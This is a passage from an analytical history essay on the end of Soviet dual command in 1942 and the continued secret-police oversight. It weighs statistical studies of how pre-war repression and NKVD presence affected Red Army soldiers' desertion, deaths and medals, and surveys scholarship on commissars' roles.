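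This explanation fits the rest of the decree less well. The Presidium mentioned that some commissars had already moved to command posts, so the army could have transferred more of them without changing who commanded a regiment. Many political workers were also poorly prepared. Beshanov, citing an official handover report from the autumn of 1940, writes that 71.5 per cent of them had less than a secondary education and only 6.2 per cent had a higher one. More than a year of war had taught the survivors a lot, but the Presidium expected many of them to need more training before taking command.

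The most likely reasons for ending dual command in October 1942 seem to be that the army was short of officers and that Stalin wanted one clearly responsible person in each unit. Growing trust in commanders made the change acceptable to him, and Mekhlis's fall removed the man most likely to object. We can only guess how much each factor mattered to Stalin, because the decree contains just the reasons he was willing to publish.

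### Who was still watching

The commander of a regiment no longer needed anyone's agreement before he gave an order, but he did not escape supervision.

| Overseer | Before 9 October 1942 | After |
|---|---|---|
| In regiments, divisions and staffs | Commissar, equal to the commander | Deputy commander for political affairs, subordinate to the commander |
| In companies and similar units | Political instructor | Deputy commander for political affairs |
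| In fronts and armies | Military Council with a political member | Unchanged |
| Secret police | Special Sections with their own chain of command | Unchanged until 1943, when the government renamed them SMERSH |

In the regiments and divisions, the October decree ended prior approval but left inspection in place. Under prior approval, a decision cannot take effect until the overseer agrees to it. Under inspection, the overseer watches what people do, or checks it afterwards, and reports it. The deputy commander now took orders from the commander, but he also belonged to a political branch with its own head in Moscow and could still send unfavourable reports there. The decree did not mention the Special Sections, whose effect on the fighting is a separate question.

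At the higher levels the change was smaller. Khrushchev was a political member at Stalingrad that autumn, and he later claimed that he and the front's commander, Andrei Yeremenko, had sent Moscow a plan for a counter-offensive at the end of September. A front's commander still had a political colleague who helped make his plans and could report to Stalin. Moscow also kept sending senior men to the fronts. General Konstantin Rokossovsky complained in his memoirs that in the summer of 1942 Stalin's deputies and the Chief of the General Staff had been with the troops when they should have been in Moscow directing the whole war. The post in which Mekhlis had done so much harm therefore survived, though the people who held it after him, such as Zhukov and Vasilevsky, were much better soldiers.

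Inspection also has a weakness because it relies on honest reports. On 23 October, two weeks after the decree, Shcherbakov pointed out to Stalin that official announcements of German losses totalled 12 million men, while the General Staff's figure was almost 10 million. The same statistics showed 23,363 Soviet soldiers taken prisoner, when the Germans had captured about four million. Kudryashov comments that the system had adjusted to what Stalin wanted to hear. This happened despite the previous fifteen months with a political representative in every regiment, and the representatives who remained had no more reason to send bad news.

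### Stalingrad and the reform

On 19 November, less than six weeks after the decree, the Red Army attacked north and south of Stalingrad and surrounded the German 6th Army. The new system may have helped commanders there react faster, because they no longer had to consult anyone, but the most important decisions, where to attack and with what, date from before the decree or came from Moscow. Soviet planners had started preparing the counter-offensive in late September, when commissars still had their powers.

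Too much else had changed to tell how far the end of dual command contributed to the Soviet victory at Stalingrad. Stalin had hurried his generals into one offensive after another in the spring, but he gave them time to prepare this one carefully and in secret. The factories that the government had moved east in 1941 had reached full production. Soviet troops struck the flanks of the German force, which Romanian troops were holding, and Hitler had stretched his armies further by sending one group towards the Caucasus and another to Stalingrad. The Germans were also weaker than a year earlier. By March 1942, according to Kudryashov, they had lost over 1.1 million men, about 35 per cent of their strength, and nearly all the tanks and heavy guns they had invaded with.

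Soviet losses seem to have fallen only modestly relative to German losses after dual command ended in 1942. Beshanov estimates that the Red Army lost 13 soldiers for every German killed in 1942 and 10 in 1943. He uses the highest estimates of Soviet deaths, so the ratios themselves are unreliable. If the trend is roughly right, the army was still losing far more soldiers than the Germans, even as it won battles, a year after it stopped requiring commissars to approve orders.

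Hitler tightened his control over the German army in the same year that Stalin began to loosen his over the Red Army. German generals complained after the war that once Hitler had taken personal command, they received narrow orders that left no room for initiative and often came with threats of punishment. They had good reason to blame Hitler for their defeat, so their testimony needs some discounting. Any trouble his tighter control caused the Germans would have helped the Red Army with or without commissars.

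## What do the wartime personnel records show about coercion and fighting?

The Soviet government stopped requiring commissars' approval in October 1942, but it kept the secret police inside the army until the end of the war. Secret-police officers served almost everywhere, so comparing battles cannot show what difference they made. But some divisions had many more officers than others, and some soldiers had grown up in places with many more arrests. Two studies use these differences to estimate how coercion changed the way soldiers fought. Both rely on People's Memory, the Russian Ministry of Defence's online archive of about 106 million wartime personnel records.

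### Soldiers who grew up near the arrests

Rozenas and colleagues' model predicts that fear makes reluctant soldiers obey while resentment makes keen ones do less. To test it, they needed to know what happened to individual soldiers and how much repression there had been near each of them before the war. People's Memory does not give each soldier an ID number, and one man's casualty report, prisoner card and medal citation are in separate files. The researchers linked these files by estimating how likely it was that two records concerned the same man, which gave them records for 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia. They then mapped 2.15 million pre-war political arrests from records collected by Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation. They measured a soldier's exposure to repression as the number of arrests within ten kilometres of his birthplace. The median was 60 arrests.

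The police had targeted ethnic minorities, better-off peasants and people in certain border regions, and soldiers from those groups might have fought differently even without these arrests. Rozenas and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

They first divided Russia into squares 25 kilometres wide and compared only soldiers born in the same square, at most 35 kilometres apart. They also allowed for age, likely ethnicity (inferred from surnames), nearby farmland, and distance to roads and the district centre. This works if chance mostly decided which villages within a square had more arrests. In 87 to 96 per cent of squares, depending on the test, the pattern of arrests was compatible with chance, although a test can easily miss a pattern when a square contains few arrests.

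The second comparison uses the borders between regions. Moscow gave each region an arrest quota, and some local security chiefs were much keener than others to exceed it, so two similar villages on opposite sides of a border could have very different numbers of arrests. The borders were also recent, since the government had split up many large regions shortly before the mass arrests of 1937–38. The researchers picked neighbouring regions whose arrest levels differed sharply after allowing for population and urbanisation, and kept the 2.8 million soldiers born within 50 kilometres of the border. The number of arrests rose by about 47 at the border into the harsher region, while distances to roads and railways, farmland and the other characteristics they checked did not change sharply.

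The table compares a soldier whose birthplace had 32 arrests nearby with one whose birthplace had none. The numbers come from the December 2022 manuscript.

| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Difference within the same square | Difference across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
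| Decorated for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Rozenas and colleagues report the same pattern in the version published in July 2024. The result for shirking is the least certain of the three. In the manuscript it is statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level, although the result for missing soldiers alone is more certain.

The border estimates are more than three times as large as the others. Counting arrests around a birthplace is a crude measure of what a soldier had seen, and that error tends to shrink the estimates within squares. Soldiers may also have reacted more strongly to arrests that looked arbitrary. But a zealous regional government may have differed in other ways, for instance by conscripting men more efficiently and getting them to the front earlier. Rozenas and colleagues looked for a jump in enlistment dates at the borders and found none.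 They accept that other differences could remain, so the smaller estimates are safer to rely on.

### How good a sign of initiative is a medal?

These results depend on inferring a soldier's motives from what happened to him. Death or a serious wound counts as obedience, and going missing counts as shirking. But "missing" often meant "captured", because Soviet officers could get into trouble for reporting prisoners. In August 1941 Stalin's Order No. 270 declared soldiers who surrendered to be deserters, whose families could be arrested. A Defence Ministry official said in 2011 that about 4.5 million of the army's five million missing had been prisoners, while by another count the share was about two-thirds. Many of these men had no choice because their armies were surrounded, as happened near Kiev and Vyazma, and they were not shirking in any ordinary sense.

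Rozenas and colleagues measured initiative by counting only four decorations, such as the medal "For Courage", which recognised individual acts at the risk of one's life and required a written account of what the soldier had done. Someone still had to notice the act, write it up and get the award approved, and a commander who distrusted the soldier might not do so.

The researchers therefore looked for signs of discrimination. Soldiers from heavily repressed places won promotion as often as others and were no more likely to serve in the infantry. They may have served slightly more often in penal units, but only about 0.1 per cent of all soldiers served in those units. Unit commanders also had no information about how many people the police had arrested near a soldier's birthplace.

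A stricter test compares soldiers who served in the same unit in the same month, under the same officers. Soldiers from more repressed places were still more likely to die or be wounded, by 0.7 to 4.2 points, and less likely to flee. But the gap in medals shrinks to about 0.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Rozenas and colleagues mention this only briefly, though it matters a lot for the claim that repression reduced initiative. Perhaps soldiers from repressed places served in units that handed out fewer medals. Or cautious men may have made everyone in their unit more cautious, so that comparing men within the unit would hide the effect. Rozenas and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right.

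Repression may even have made the army slightly better at taking ground. Using 225 battles, Rozenas and colleagues identified the patterns of deaths, disappearances and medals that accompanied Soviet advances, and used them to build an index of how resolutely each unit fought. Units whose soldiers came from more repressed places scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on average, a very small difference. Fewer of these units scored very low or very high, as the model predicts.

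### Blocking detachments and the officers who ran them

All of this concerns soldiers' experiences before they joined up. Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, study what the army did to them after that. They define fratricidal coercion as the use or threat of violence by military authorities against their own soldiers.

The clearest example of coercion is the blocking detachment, troops placed behind the front line to stop soldiers from retreating or deserting. In September 1941 Stalin ordered every rifle regiment to form a blocking company. Officers of the Special Sections commanded these companies, each made up of about a hundred ordinary soldiers. The companies were to patrol the rear and "liquidate instigators of panic and flight". The Special Sections could detain and punish deserters without a military tribunal. Order No. 227 of July 1942, the "Not a Step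 Back" order, again required blocking units, which were to detain or execute soldiers who retreated.

Much of the blocking detachments' work seems to have been setting up checkpoints on roads, catching stragglers and sending them back to the front, although they are popularly pictured as machine-gunners firing into the backs of their own men. They also shot deserters. It is hard to know how much of their work was shooting and how much was returning men to the front, because most documents on the detachments are still classified.

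Lyall and Zhukov therefore counted the officers instead. Memorial has published the service histories of 41,383 secret-police officers, and 25,079 of them served in the Special Sections or SMERSH during the war. The histories give their units and dates, so the researchers could count how many were with each division in each month. The average was ten and the highest 243, in the 303rd Rifle Division in November 1943. Memorial's list covers people who worked in state security between 1935 and 1939, so it probably misses many officers who joined during the war.

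According to *Appendices*, the online supplement to Lyall and Zhukov (2024), infantry divisions had more secret police officers than armoured ones. The number was also higher in divisions with more non-Russians, peasants and older men. Divisions whose soldiers had been exposed to twice as much pre-war repression had about 8 per cent more of these officers. The secret police evidently put more officers where they expected soldiers to desert, so a simple comparison of divisions would make it look as if the police caused desertion, even if they did not.

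### Doubling the secret police

To get round this, Lyall and Zhukov followed 1,048 divisions over the 48 months from June 1941 to May 1945 and gave each division, battle and month its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect. Roughly, they compared each division with itself, asking whether it did better or worse than usual when it had more secret-police officers than usual. Neither a division that always fought badly nor a month that was terrible for the whole army can produce the result by itself.

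The first column below gives the average division's monthly rate, and the second gives the change that Lyall and Zhukov associate with doubling the number of secret-police officers.

| Outcome | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 12% of monthly losses | −1.4 points |
| Captured | 2.2% of monthly losses | −0.2 points |
| Deserted | 0.2% of monthly losses | −0.06 points |
| Killed | 39.6% of monthly losses | +0.52 points |
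| Decorated for bravery | 16.4% of personnel | −0.34 points |

Here "losses" covers everyone who left the division that month, including men who were transferred or honourably discharged.

The pattern is the same as for pre-war repression, but the effects differ greatly in size. Disappearances fell by 1.4 points from 12 per cent, or about an eighth, while medals fell by 0.34 points from 16.4 per cent, or only about a fiftieth. If medals are a fair measure of initiative, a larger secret police presence was associated with much less flight and slightly less initiative.

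The two kinds of coercion also interacted, though not consistently. Extra secret police were associated with a larger drop in medals in divisions where the NKVD had arrested more officers in 1936–38, but not in divisions whose soldiers had grown up near more civilian arrests. The first finding fits the idea that officers who had seen their colleagues disappear took fewer risks when the police were around. But the purge data cover only the 729 units that already existed in 1938, and medals are indirect evidence of commanders' decisions.

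The supplement also reports results for officers separately. Having more secret police had a smaller effect on flight among officers than among soldiers, and about the same effect on medals. Medals for valour are an especially poor measure of initiative in officers. A colonel who sees that his orders are out of date and pulls his regiment back across a river in time shows great initiative, but he does not get a medal "For Courage" for it.

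### How many soldiers is that?

Lyall and Zhukov make an arithmetic error when they convert their percentages into numbers of men. They write that, in an average division, doubling the secret police was associated with about two fewer missing soldiers a month and about three more deaths, so that for every two men the police stopped from fleeing, three stayed and died.

They multiplied the average number of missing soldiers in a division each month, 137, by 1.4 per cent to get two, and the 549 killed by 0.52 per cent to get three. But the estimate is that missing men fell by 1.4 percentage points as a share of all the division's losses, not that their number fell by 1.4 per cent, so the percentage should be multiplied by the division's total losses.

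The averages in the supplement imply total losses of 1,100 to 1,400 men a month. The 549 killed are 39.6 per cent of losses, which gives a total of 1,386, while the 137 missing are 12 per cent, which gives 1,142. The totals differ because averaging percentages doesn't give the same result as calculating a percentage from averages. At those totals, doubling the secret police was associated with 16 to 19 fewer missing men and six or seven more deaths a month.

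Both changes are shares of the same total, so its exact size does not affect the comparison. There were about 2.7 fewer missing men for each extra death (1.4 / 0.52). The published sentence has the ratio the wrong way round.

Even the extra deaths are doubtful, because Lyall and Zhukov measure deaths as a share of losses, and that share rises when fewer men go missing. Suppose a division loses 1,000 men in a month, of whom 120 are missing and 396 killed. If 16 of the missing had stayed with the division and nobody else's fate had changed, it would have lost 984 men. The share missing would fall by 1.4 points, from 12 to 10.6 per cent, and the share killed would rise by about 0.6 points, from 39.6 to 40.2 per cent, without a single extra death. Lyall and Zhukov estimate a rise of 0.52 points, so the way they measured deaths could account for all of it.

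Men who are not allowed to retreat presumably die more often, and some of the 16 would have been killed, but we cannot work out from these figures how many men died because of the secret police. The estimate for deaths was also the least robust in the supplement. It was no longer statistically significant when Lyall and Zhukov accounted for the number of secret-police officers in the other divisions of the same army, while the results for missing men and medals remained significant.

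The word "doubling" is a smaller problem. The coefficients in the supplement are close to those in the article (0.63 for deaths, −1.43 for missing men and −0.29 for medals), but the supplement describes them as the effects of a change in the natural logarithm of the number of officers. Doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by only 0.69. If the supplement is right, doubling the police was associated with about 1 point fewer missing, 0.4 points more killed and 0.2 points fewer decorated. Every effect is then smaller, but their order by size stays the same.

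Divisions with more NKVD officers reported fewer missing men, and this finding looks solid. When Lyall and Zhukov shuffled the officers at random among divisions 10,000 times, no shuffle produced an effect on missing men as large as the real one. Any bias probably makes the estimate too small, because if the NKVD sent more officers to divisions it expected to crack, the estimate would understate how well they prevented flight. Commanders might have reported fewer men missing because the police were watching, but then they should have reported more prisoners, and they reported fewer.

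### Two divisions at Leningrad

To see how the police might have had these effects, Lyall and Zhukov compared two infantry divisions in the defence of Leningrad, the 168th and the 90th. Both belonged to the 55th Army, had at least ten thousand men when the battle began and had similar numbers of guns and vehicles. In September 1941 both were retreating towards Kolpino, a town on the southern approaches to the city, and ended up side by side. But the 168th had 57 secret-police officers and the 90th had one.

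The article reports the October results as percentages of 437 personnel records for the 168th and 381 for the 90th. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of men.

| October 1941 | 168th Division (57 officers) | 90th Division (1 officer) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 148 (33.9%) | 72 (18.9%) |
| Missing | 147 (33.6%) | 130 (34.1%) |
| Captured | 16 (3.7%) | 77 (20.2%) |
| Punished | 5 (1.1%) | 7 (1.8%) |
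| Decorated for bravery | 8 (1.8%) | 19 (5.0%) |

An officer of the 168th recalled that an order arrived around 21 September to shoot anyone who abandoned his position without permission. The secret police put checkpoints on the roads, stopped groups of men heading for Leningrad and sent them back to the front, with help from the divisional staff. He thought these measures completely restored discipline. By 10 October the division had pushed the Germans back and held a perimeter of 12 to 15 kilometres, and it counterattacked three more times before the end of the month.

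Discipline broke down in the 90th. Soldiers ignored orders to counterattack, put on civilian clothes to get past German patrols and slipped away at night. One man remembered a joke that somebody should arrest the officers so they would be easier to find. Others talked openly about surrender. In October the commander and the commissar reported that only 600 men were available for duty. The division counterattacked only once in six weeks, because its commanders feared that an advance would give their men more chances to desert. The division repeatedly asked for more staff for its Special Section, among other things.

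This comparison is the best evidence in either study that coercion could do more good than harm. When Leningrad was in danger of falling, the division with the secret police held its ground, while the 90th, which had none, mostly did not. The comparison also complicates the idea that supervision makes an army timid, since the 90th was the more passive division. Its commanders avoided attacking because nobody was there to stop their men from running.

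The 168th suffered heavily as a result. Its commander, General Andrey Bondarev, ordered several counterattacks without artillery preparation, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought they were needed. Lyall and Zhukov argue that the police presence encouraged these assaults, since a general can more easily order a hopeless attack if he knows his men will go. That seems plausible, but it is hard to show from one case. Plenty of Soviet commanders attacked without enough artillery in 1941, many of them presumably with fewer secret policemen than Bondarev's 57.

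The comparison also doesn't prove that the police made the difference between the two divisions. The 90th was short of officers and had lost contact with its own regiments, and the army had to more or less rebuild it in mid-September. Three of its commanders were killed, one of them after two days in the job, and a tribunal sentenced a fourth to eight years' hard labour. A division in that state might have collapsed however many policemen it had, and its condition might also explain why it had only one. Lyall and Zhukov reply that newly formed divisions, unlike the 90th, usually had more deaths as well as more missing men, but a new division is not in the same position as one that keeps losing its commanders.

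The medals are even harder to interpret. The difference is only 19 decorations against 8, and Lyall and Zhukov point out that many of the 90th's men fought bravely to escape rather than to drive the Germans back. The records are also very incomplete. The 90th had shrunk from about ten thousand men to 600, and fewer than 400 records describe what happened to it in October. A division that is falling apart keeps poor records, and men who vanished without trace are the most likely to be missing from them.

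### Blocking detachments in other wars

Lyall and Zhukov then examined whether the Soviet pattern holds elsewhere. They compiled data on 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011 and recorded which armies used blocking detachments. Those armies had fewer soldiers missing but more killed and wounded, with no clear difference in the number of prisoners. They also lost a larger part of their force overall. Because this last result compares losses with the army's initial strength, it avoids the problem with shares and is better evidence than the Soviet figures that coercion leads to more deaths.

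Coercion might make up for a high death toll if frightened soldiers also killed more of the enemy. To check, Lyall and Zhukov calculated a loss-exchange ratio, which is the enemy's permanent losses divided by an army's own. If an army loses 1,000 men and the enemy loses 2,000, its ratio is 2. Armies with blocking detachments had significantly lower ratios than those without. All these results held when they excluded the Second World War.

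The countries that used blocking detachments also did worse in their wars as a whole.

| Countries at war since 1939 | Won | Lost | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| With blocking detachments | 27.8% | 42% | about 30% |
| Without | 37.3% | 30% | about 33% |

Blocking detachments and defeat may appear together because losing armies deploy the detachments, an objection that Lyall and Zhukov raise themselves. An army that is winning has little need to stop its soldiers from running away. Stalin ordered blocking companies in September 1941 and blocking units in July 1942, both times when his armies were already in retreat. Lyall and Zhukov call the detachments a possible "gamble for resurrection" by armies that are already losing.

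They tried to allow for this by adjusting for national power, type of government, distance from home, country and decade. The adjusted estimate is that blocking detachments lower the probability of victory by 50 percentage points. That is about five times the difference in the table and more than the 37.3 per cent of wars that the other countries won, so it cannot be literally true of a typical country. When an adjustment makes an effect five times bigger, the estimate usually rests on a few unusual cases. The simple percentages are more believable, although they do not show what caused what.

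This problem affects the battle results less, because they compare armies within the same war and account for the balance of forces. But a desperate army could still differ from its enemy in ways the data do not cover, such as exhaustion, hunger or bad officers. Each of these would raise its losses and also give its government a reason to put troops behind the line.

### What the police records cannot say about commissars

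Lyall and Zhukov left political officers out of their count because they wanted to measure the people whose job was to find and punish disloyal soldiers, and commissars and political instructors also had other duties. Their results are therefore about the secret police and do not test dual command.

The Special Sections inspected and arrested, while commissars had to approve a commander's decisions in advance. This difference matters because the delays, divided responsibility and amateur interference blamed on commissars come mainly from that approval, so a count of policemen would not capture them. The count might capture the effects of fear, and the records suggest that fear kept men at the front. The evidence that fear reduced initiative is weaker.

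The Leningrad comparison supports the same point on a small scale. The 90th Division fell apart even though it had a commissar under the restored dual command. A commissar alone evidently did not provide whatever the secret police contributed to the 168th.

The association between secret police and deaths was strongest after Order No. 227 and peaked in December 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, two months after the government had abolished the commissars. This timing suggests that the coercion these records measure did not depend on the commissar's second signature. Lyall and Zhukov's method cannot be used to tell whether divisions fought differently once that signature was no longer required. Every division lost its commissar in the same month, and they gave each month its own baseline, so any effect of the reform on the whole army is included in the baselines from October 1942 onward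 and cannot be measured separately.

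## What did commissars add to the army?

Much of a political officer's work was teaching soldiers to read, explaining the war to them and dealing with their complaints, rather than approving orders. He was also supposed to lead by example in battle. The best case for the commissars rests on this work, but most of the evidence for it is testimony, much of it from people who wanted political officers to look good.

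### Reading lessons, letters and food

According to Connolly, the main job of a company's political instructor in the 1920s was to set up schools that taught soldiers to read and to accept the Party's ideas. Connolly relies on the Soviet Military Encyclopedia, which may have exaggerated the Party's contribution to literacy, and he gives no figures for how many men learned to read. But many conscripts were peasants with little schooling, and the army would have benefited from soldiers who could read orders.

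O'Grady (1980), in *The Political Officer in the Soviet Army*, describes similar work half a century later. By then the *zampolit* looked after his soldiers' mail, hygiene and meals. When one soldier's mother fell ill, his *zampolit* went with him to the post office to send an urgent telegram about his travel permit. Another political officer held a series of talks with a difficult soldier, then praised his improvement in front of the unit and wrote to the soldier's wife about it. O'Grady, a US Army major, took these stories from Soviet publications meant to show political officers at their best, so they are better evidence of what the job was supposed to be than of how often anyone did it well. He also saw a risk that a commander whose deputy handled all the soldiers' troubles would hardly know his own men.

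Soldiers liked the commissars' lectures less than their help with telegrams. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) reports that political training bored the average serviceman and that the leadership mostly responded by adding more of it. But these were peacetime conscripts, and soldiers in combat might have listened more closely to someone explaining why they had to hold a position.

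### Did political officers keep soldiers fighting?

*Why Stalin's Soldiers Fought* (Reese, 2011) considers political officers alongside inspiring commanders, loyalty within small units, patriotism, hatred of the Germans and fear of the secret police. According to Nofi's review, Reese drew on letters, diaries, interviews and memoirs, and thinks coercion mattered less than people have assumed. Each of these sources has its own bias. For example, wartime censors read the letters, and veterans wrote their memoirs knowing that they had won. Reese's conclusion is compatible with the finding that more secret police meant fewer missing men, because most soldiers in an average division were not about to run away anyway.

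His comparison of two wars is more useful for judging commissars. By his figures, cited in another review of the book (Kunikov, 2012), the Red Army lost 131,000 men dead or permanently missing in the war with Finland, but only 5,486 captured. In 1941 the Germans took millions of prisoners. Regiments had commissars throughout the Finnish war, and had them again when the Germans surrounded the armies near Kiev and Vyazma. Soldiers had also surrendered in large numbers in the first weeks of the German invasion, before the commissars returned. Commissars may have affected morale, but they did not determine whether surrounded men surrendered.

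Reese puts more weight on orders and leadership. In Finland, small surrounded units could dig in and defend themselves on all sides. In 1941 the Stavka forbade threatened armies to manoeuvre out of danger, and once surrounded, these armies tried to break out in disorder. The men who escaped were mostly in small groups that the Germans overlooked, or under a determined commander who held his unit together. Presumably either a good commissar or a good captain could have provided that leadership.

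Veterans disagreed about their political officers. Grigoriy Bruk, a soldier in 1941, remembered the "excellent politruks" of his military school, who knew how to convince people and raise morale. The quotation comes from a machine translation on a video-game forum, in a thread called *Political comissars in Red Army*, which a user started to defend the commissars' reputation. Bruk's school may also have had better political staff than most regiments. In Ukraine, also in 1941, a group of two hundred soldiers decided to force their way over to the Germans and, by their own account, killed the commissars who tried to stop them.

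Robert Bernheim, in a thesis on the Commissar Order of 6 June 1941, writes that Hitler and his high command regarded commissars as the foremost leaders of resistance and told front-line troops to shoot any they captured. The order is limited evidence of what commissars added in battle, because the Germans issued it before they had fought the Red Army, when its regiments had deputy commanders for political affairs rather than commissars. It also makes deaths among political officers a poor measure of their bravery, since some were killed after capture.

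*Anti-Kommissar-Flugblätter* (Wesołowski, 2001) examines German leaflets from 1941 and 1942 that tried to undermine the political officers' authority with their own men. The propagandists may have targeted commissars because they were holding units together. They may equally have noticed that many soldiers already disliked commissars and tried to exploit this.

The strongest claim for political officers comes from Stalingrad. Washington Free Beacon's *Giving Ivan Depth* reviews a book by the historian Jochen Hellbeck, who argues that the ideology these officers promoted did more to make soldiers fight than the threat of execution. The officers held discussions in the front line and went over the day's fighting with the men. Hellbeck relied heavily on Soviet historians' interviews with soldiers at Stalingrad. Few soldiers would have told an official interviewer that they fought for fear of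 execution, so the interviews probably exaggerate the importance of ideology. I still find it plausible that the talks helped, because exhausted men usually want to know what their losses are for.

### Taking over from a dead commander

Soldiers whose officers have been killed need someone to take charge quickly, and a political officer was usually close by. Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, was a political officer in the Second World War, and his memoirs give the wartime slogan as "Do it the way I'm doing it". By 1980 the memoirs were compulsory reading in the army's political classes and had won him the Lenin Prize, so although they show the ideal well, they are very poor evidence of how political officers behaved.

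The best-documented case of a political officer taking command came much later, in March 1969, during a border clash with China on Damansky Island. The officer, a lieutenant colonel, took over after the commander was killed and a deputy wounded. The CIA treats this as exceptional, because by then another line officer normally stepped in first. Ten years earlier the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had wanted political officers trained so that any of them could replace a commander.

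During the war with Germany, the army often had fewer line officers left to choose commanders from. A commissar who had spent a year at the front knew his regiment and might have led it well. But only some political officers were ready to command, as the October 1942 decree recognised.

### Were the two men rivals or partners?

During the Cold War, Western scholars disagreed about whether the Party and the army were natural opponents. Roman Kolkowicz, in *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (1966), argued that they were, because professional officers want to run their own affairs and a ruling party cannot safely let people with so many weapons do so. He thought the Party had dominated the army under Stalin through an elaborate system of control and indoctrination. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) adds that commanders faced several rival sources of authority and that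 the Party kept officers unsure of their standing.

William Odom, in *Party Military Connection*, objected to Kolkowicz's assumption that more political control must mean less professional skill. Odom thought officers and Party officials had similar values and jobs, since both spent their careers controlling other people's behaviour. He expected more quarrels between levels of the same bureaucracy, or between personal cliques, than between the Party and the army.

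Timothy Colton argued in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979) that the Party's organs in the army had become a poor means of control, and that commissars and their successors had worked as allies of the commanders. In his view, the army stayed loyal because its interests overlapped with the Party's and because officers had a say in political decisions that mattered to them.

Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, argues that the relationship changed over time. In the early 1920s it fitted Huntington's subjective control, in which the regime intrudes on the army. Herspring thinks that as officers absorbed the regime's values, they and the political officers came to depend on each other, and control looked more like Huntington's objective kind. This could explain why Kolkowicz and Colton both had good examples to support their views.

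The best-known cases from 1937 to 1942 mostly support Odom. Chuikov, a general, and Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, agreed to shoot both Vinogradov and the head of his political department, so the conflict was between the army's headquarters and the men below it. Timoshenko and Khrushchev went to Moscow together to ask for a bigger offensive. Voroshilov's list of 300 officers to purge resulted from a feud between two groups of soldiers. Kozlov and Mekhlis in the Crimea are Kolkowicz's best example, though Mekhlis was not an ordinary commissar. But four notorious cases are not a fair sample of several hundred divisions, and a commander and commissar who got along would have left little trace in the records.

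Herspring's account, in which officers steadily absorbed the regime's values, does not easily explain why the government restored commissars in 1937 and again in 1941, when most officers had made their careers in the Red Army. One answer is that a regiment's commander and commissar could get along well while Stalin distrusted both, as he evidently did in 1937.

Reviewers praised Colton for surveying the Soviet military press and for his extensive use of memoirs by wartime commanders. But according to the CIA, the Main Political Directorate, which ran the commissars, supervised the military press and publishing houses. A retired general who wanted to criticize his commissar in print needed approval from the commissar's former colleagues, so the memoirs probably make relations between commanders and commissars look friendlier than they were. Connolly did find articles from 1980 in the army's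 newspaper about commanders and *zampolits* who argued over training time and discipline, but they nearly always had an uplifting ending.

### When the overseer covers for the commander

If commanders and commissars often cooperated, close monitoring did less harm than its critics suggest. A commissar who trusts his commander signs an order at once and does not interfere with the plan, but he is also less likely to report the commander.

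The simplified version of Feaver's game makes the cost visible. If the government relies on a commissar, d, the chance that it detects shirking, has two parts, so that

d = v × h

where v is the chance that the commissar sees the shirking and h is the chance that he reports it. As before, the commander gains 4 by shirking and always loses 10 if the government detects it. If the commissar sees 60 per cent of the shirking and reports all of it, the commander expects to lose 6 and works. If he reports only half, d falls to 30 per cent, the commander expects to lose 3, and he shirks. The commissar has to report more than two-thirds of what he sees for the monitoring to work.

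In July 1941 the government made commissars and commanders share responsibility for failure. This gave a commissar good reason to prevent failures, but also to hide any that happened. Suppose that reporting a failure gives him a 50 per cent chance of sharing the punishment, while the secret police have a 30 per cent chance of finding out if he keeps quiet. If the punishment is the same either way, he does better to keep quiet. If the police have a 70 per cent chance of finding out, he does better to report it. A second overseer with a separate chain of command can therefore make the first one report more honestly. This may be one reason why the government never relied on commissars alone, although it also wanted the secret police's Special Sections to catch spies and deserters.

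Most of the evidence that political officers covered for commanders comes from the 1970s. The CIA explains that a commander needed a good political assessment from his *zampolit* to be promoted, while the *zampolit* needed his commander's cooperation to do his job and advance, so both avoided quarrels that could damage their careers. O'Grady thought a junior political officer would rarely work against his superior's wishes, and considered it an open question whether such an officer was loyal first to the army or to the political apparatus. In 1976 a Party decree warned against manipulating candidate memberships to improve the figures sent to higher headquarters, and the political organs took some of the blame. The decree is about the closest the evidence comes to showing that overseers falsified reports.

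This may not have been true in 1941. A commissar, unlike a *zampolit*, was in a position to quarrel with his commander, and during the purges a commissar who shielded an arrested commander was in serious danger himself. But the absurdly low count of Soviet prisoners in the official statistics of October 1942 suggests that having political officers in every regiment had not stopped false reports from reaching Moscow. The officers may have helped write those reports, or may not have known what had happened to the missing men.

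A commissar who was friendly with his commander might overlook a padded report or an unauthorised retreat, but he was unlikely to sign an order that handed his own regiment to the enemy, especially when the Germans would shoot him. Collusion therefore did more damage to the commissars' job in 1941, enforcing orders, than to their original job of preventing treason. Commissars still sometimes failed to prevent treason. Trotsky's *Commanders and Commissars* (1919) discusses a report that Kotomin, a former Red brigade commander, wrote for the Whites after defecting to them.

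### Morale without the signature

Commissars looked after soldiers' morale and welfare and controlled the commander's orders. According to the CIA, the senior political officer at each level in the Second World War had to countersign every written combat order before it took effect. In October 1942 the army ended the commissars' control over orders but kept their morale and welfare work.

Nearly all the benefits described above came from the first job. A commissar could teach a soldier to read, send a telegram for him or explain why his company was fighting without having a veto over attacks. Herspring (2001), in *Soldiers, Commissars, and Chaplains*, argues that every army, whatever its ideology, needs someone to motivate soldiers and raise their morale. Connolly compares the *zampolit*'s work on family problems with that of an American military chaplain, who has no say over operations.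 The main benefit of controlling orders was that it let the government use the Tsar's officers in 1918, but hardly any of them were left by 1942.

One argument for dual command is that the two jobs may have supported each other. Soldiers may have taken their complaints to the commissar because he was the commander's equal and could get something done, while a political officer ranked below the commander might have been reluctant to raise a complaint about him. But the commissar needed power over food and supplies to help these soldiers, not a veto in battle. Later political deputies also kept some independence under one-man command. O'Grady writes that commanders could not discipline them or write their efficiency reports.

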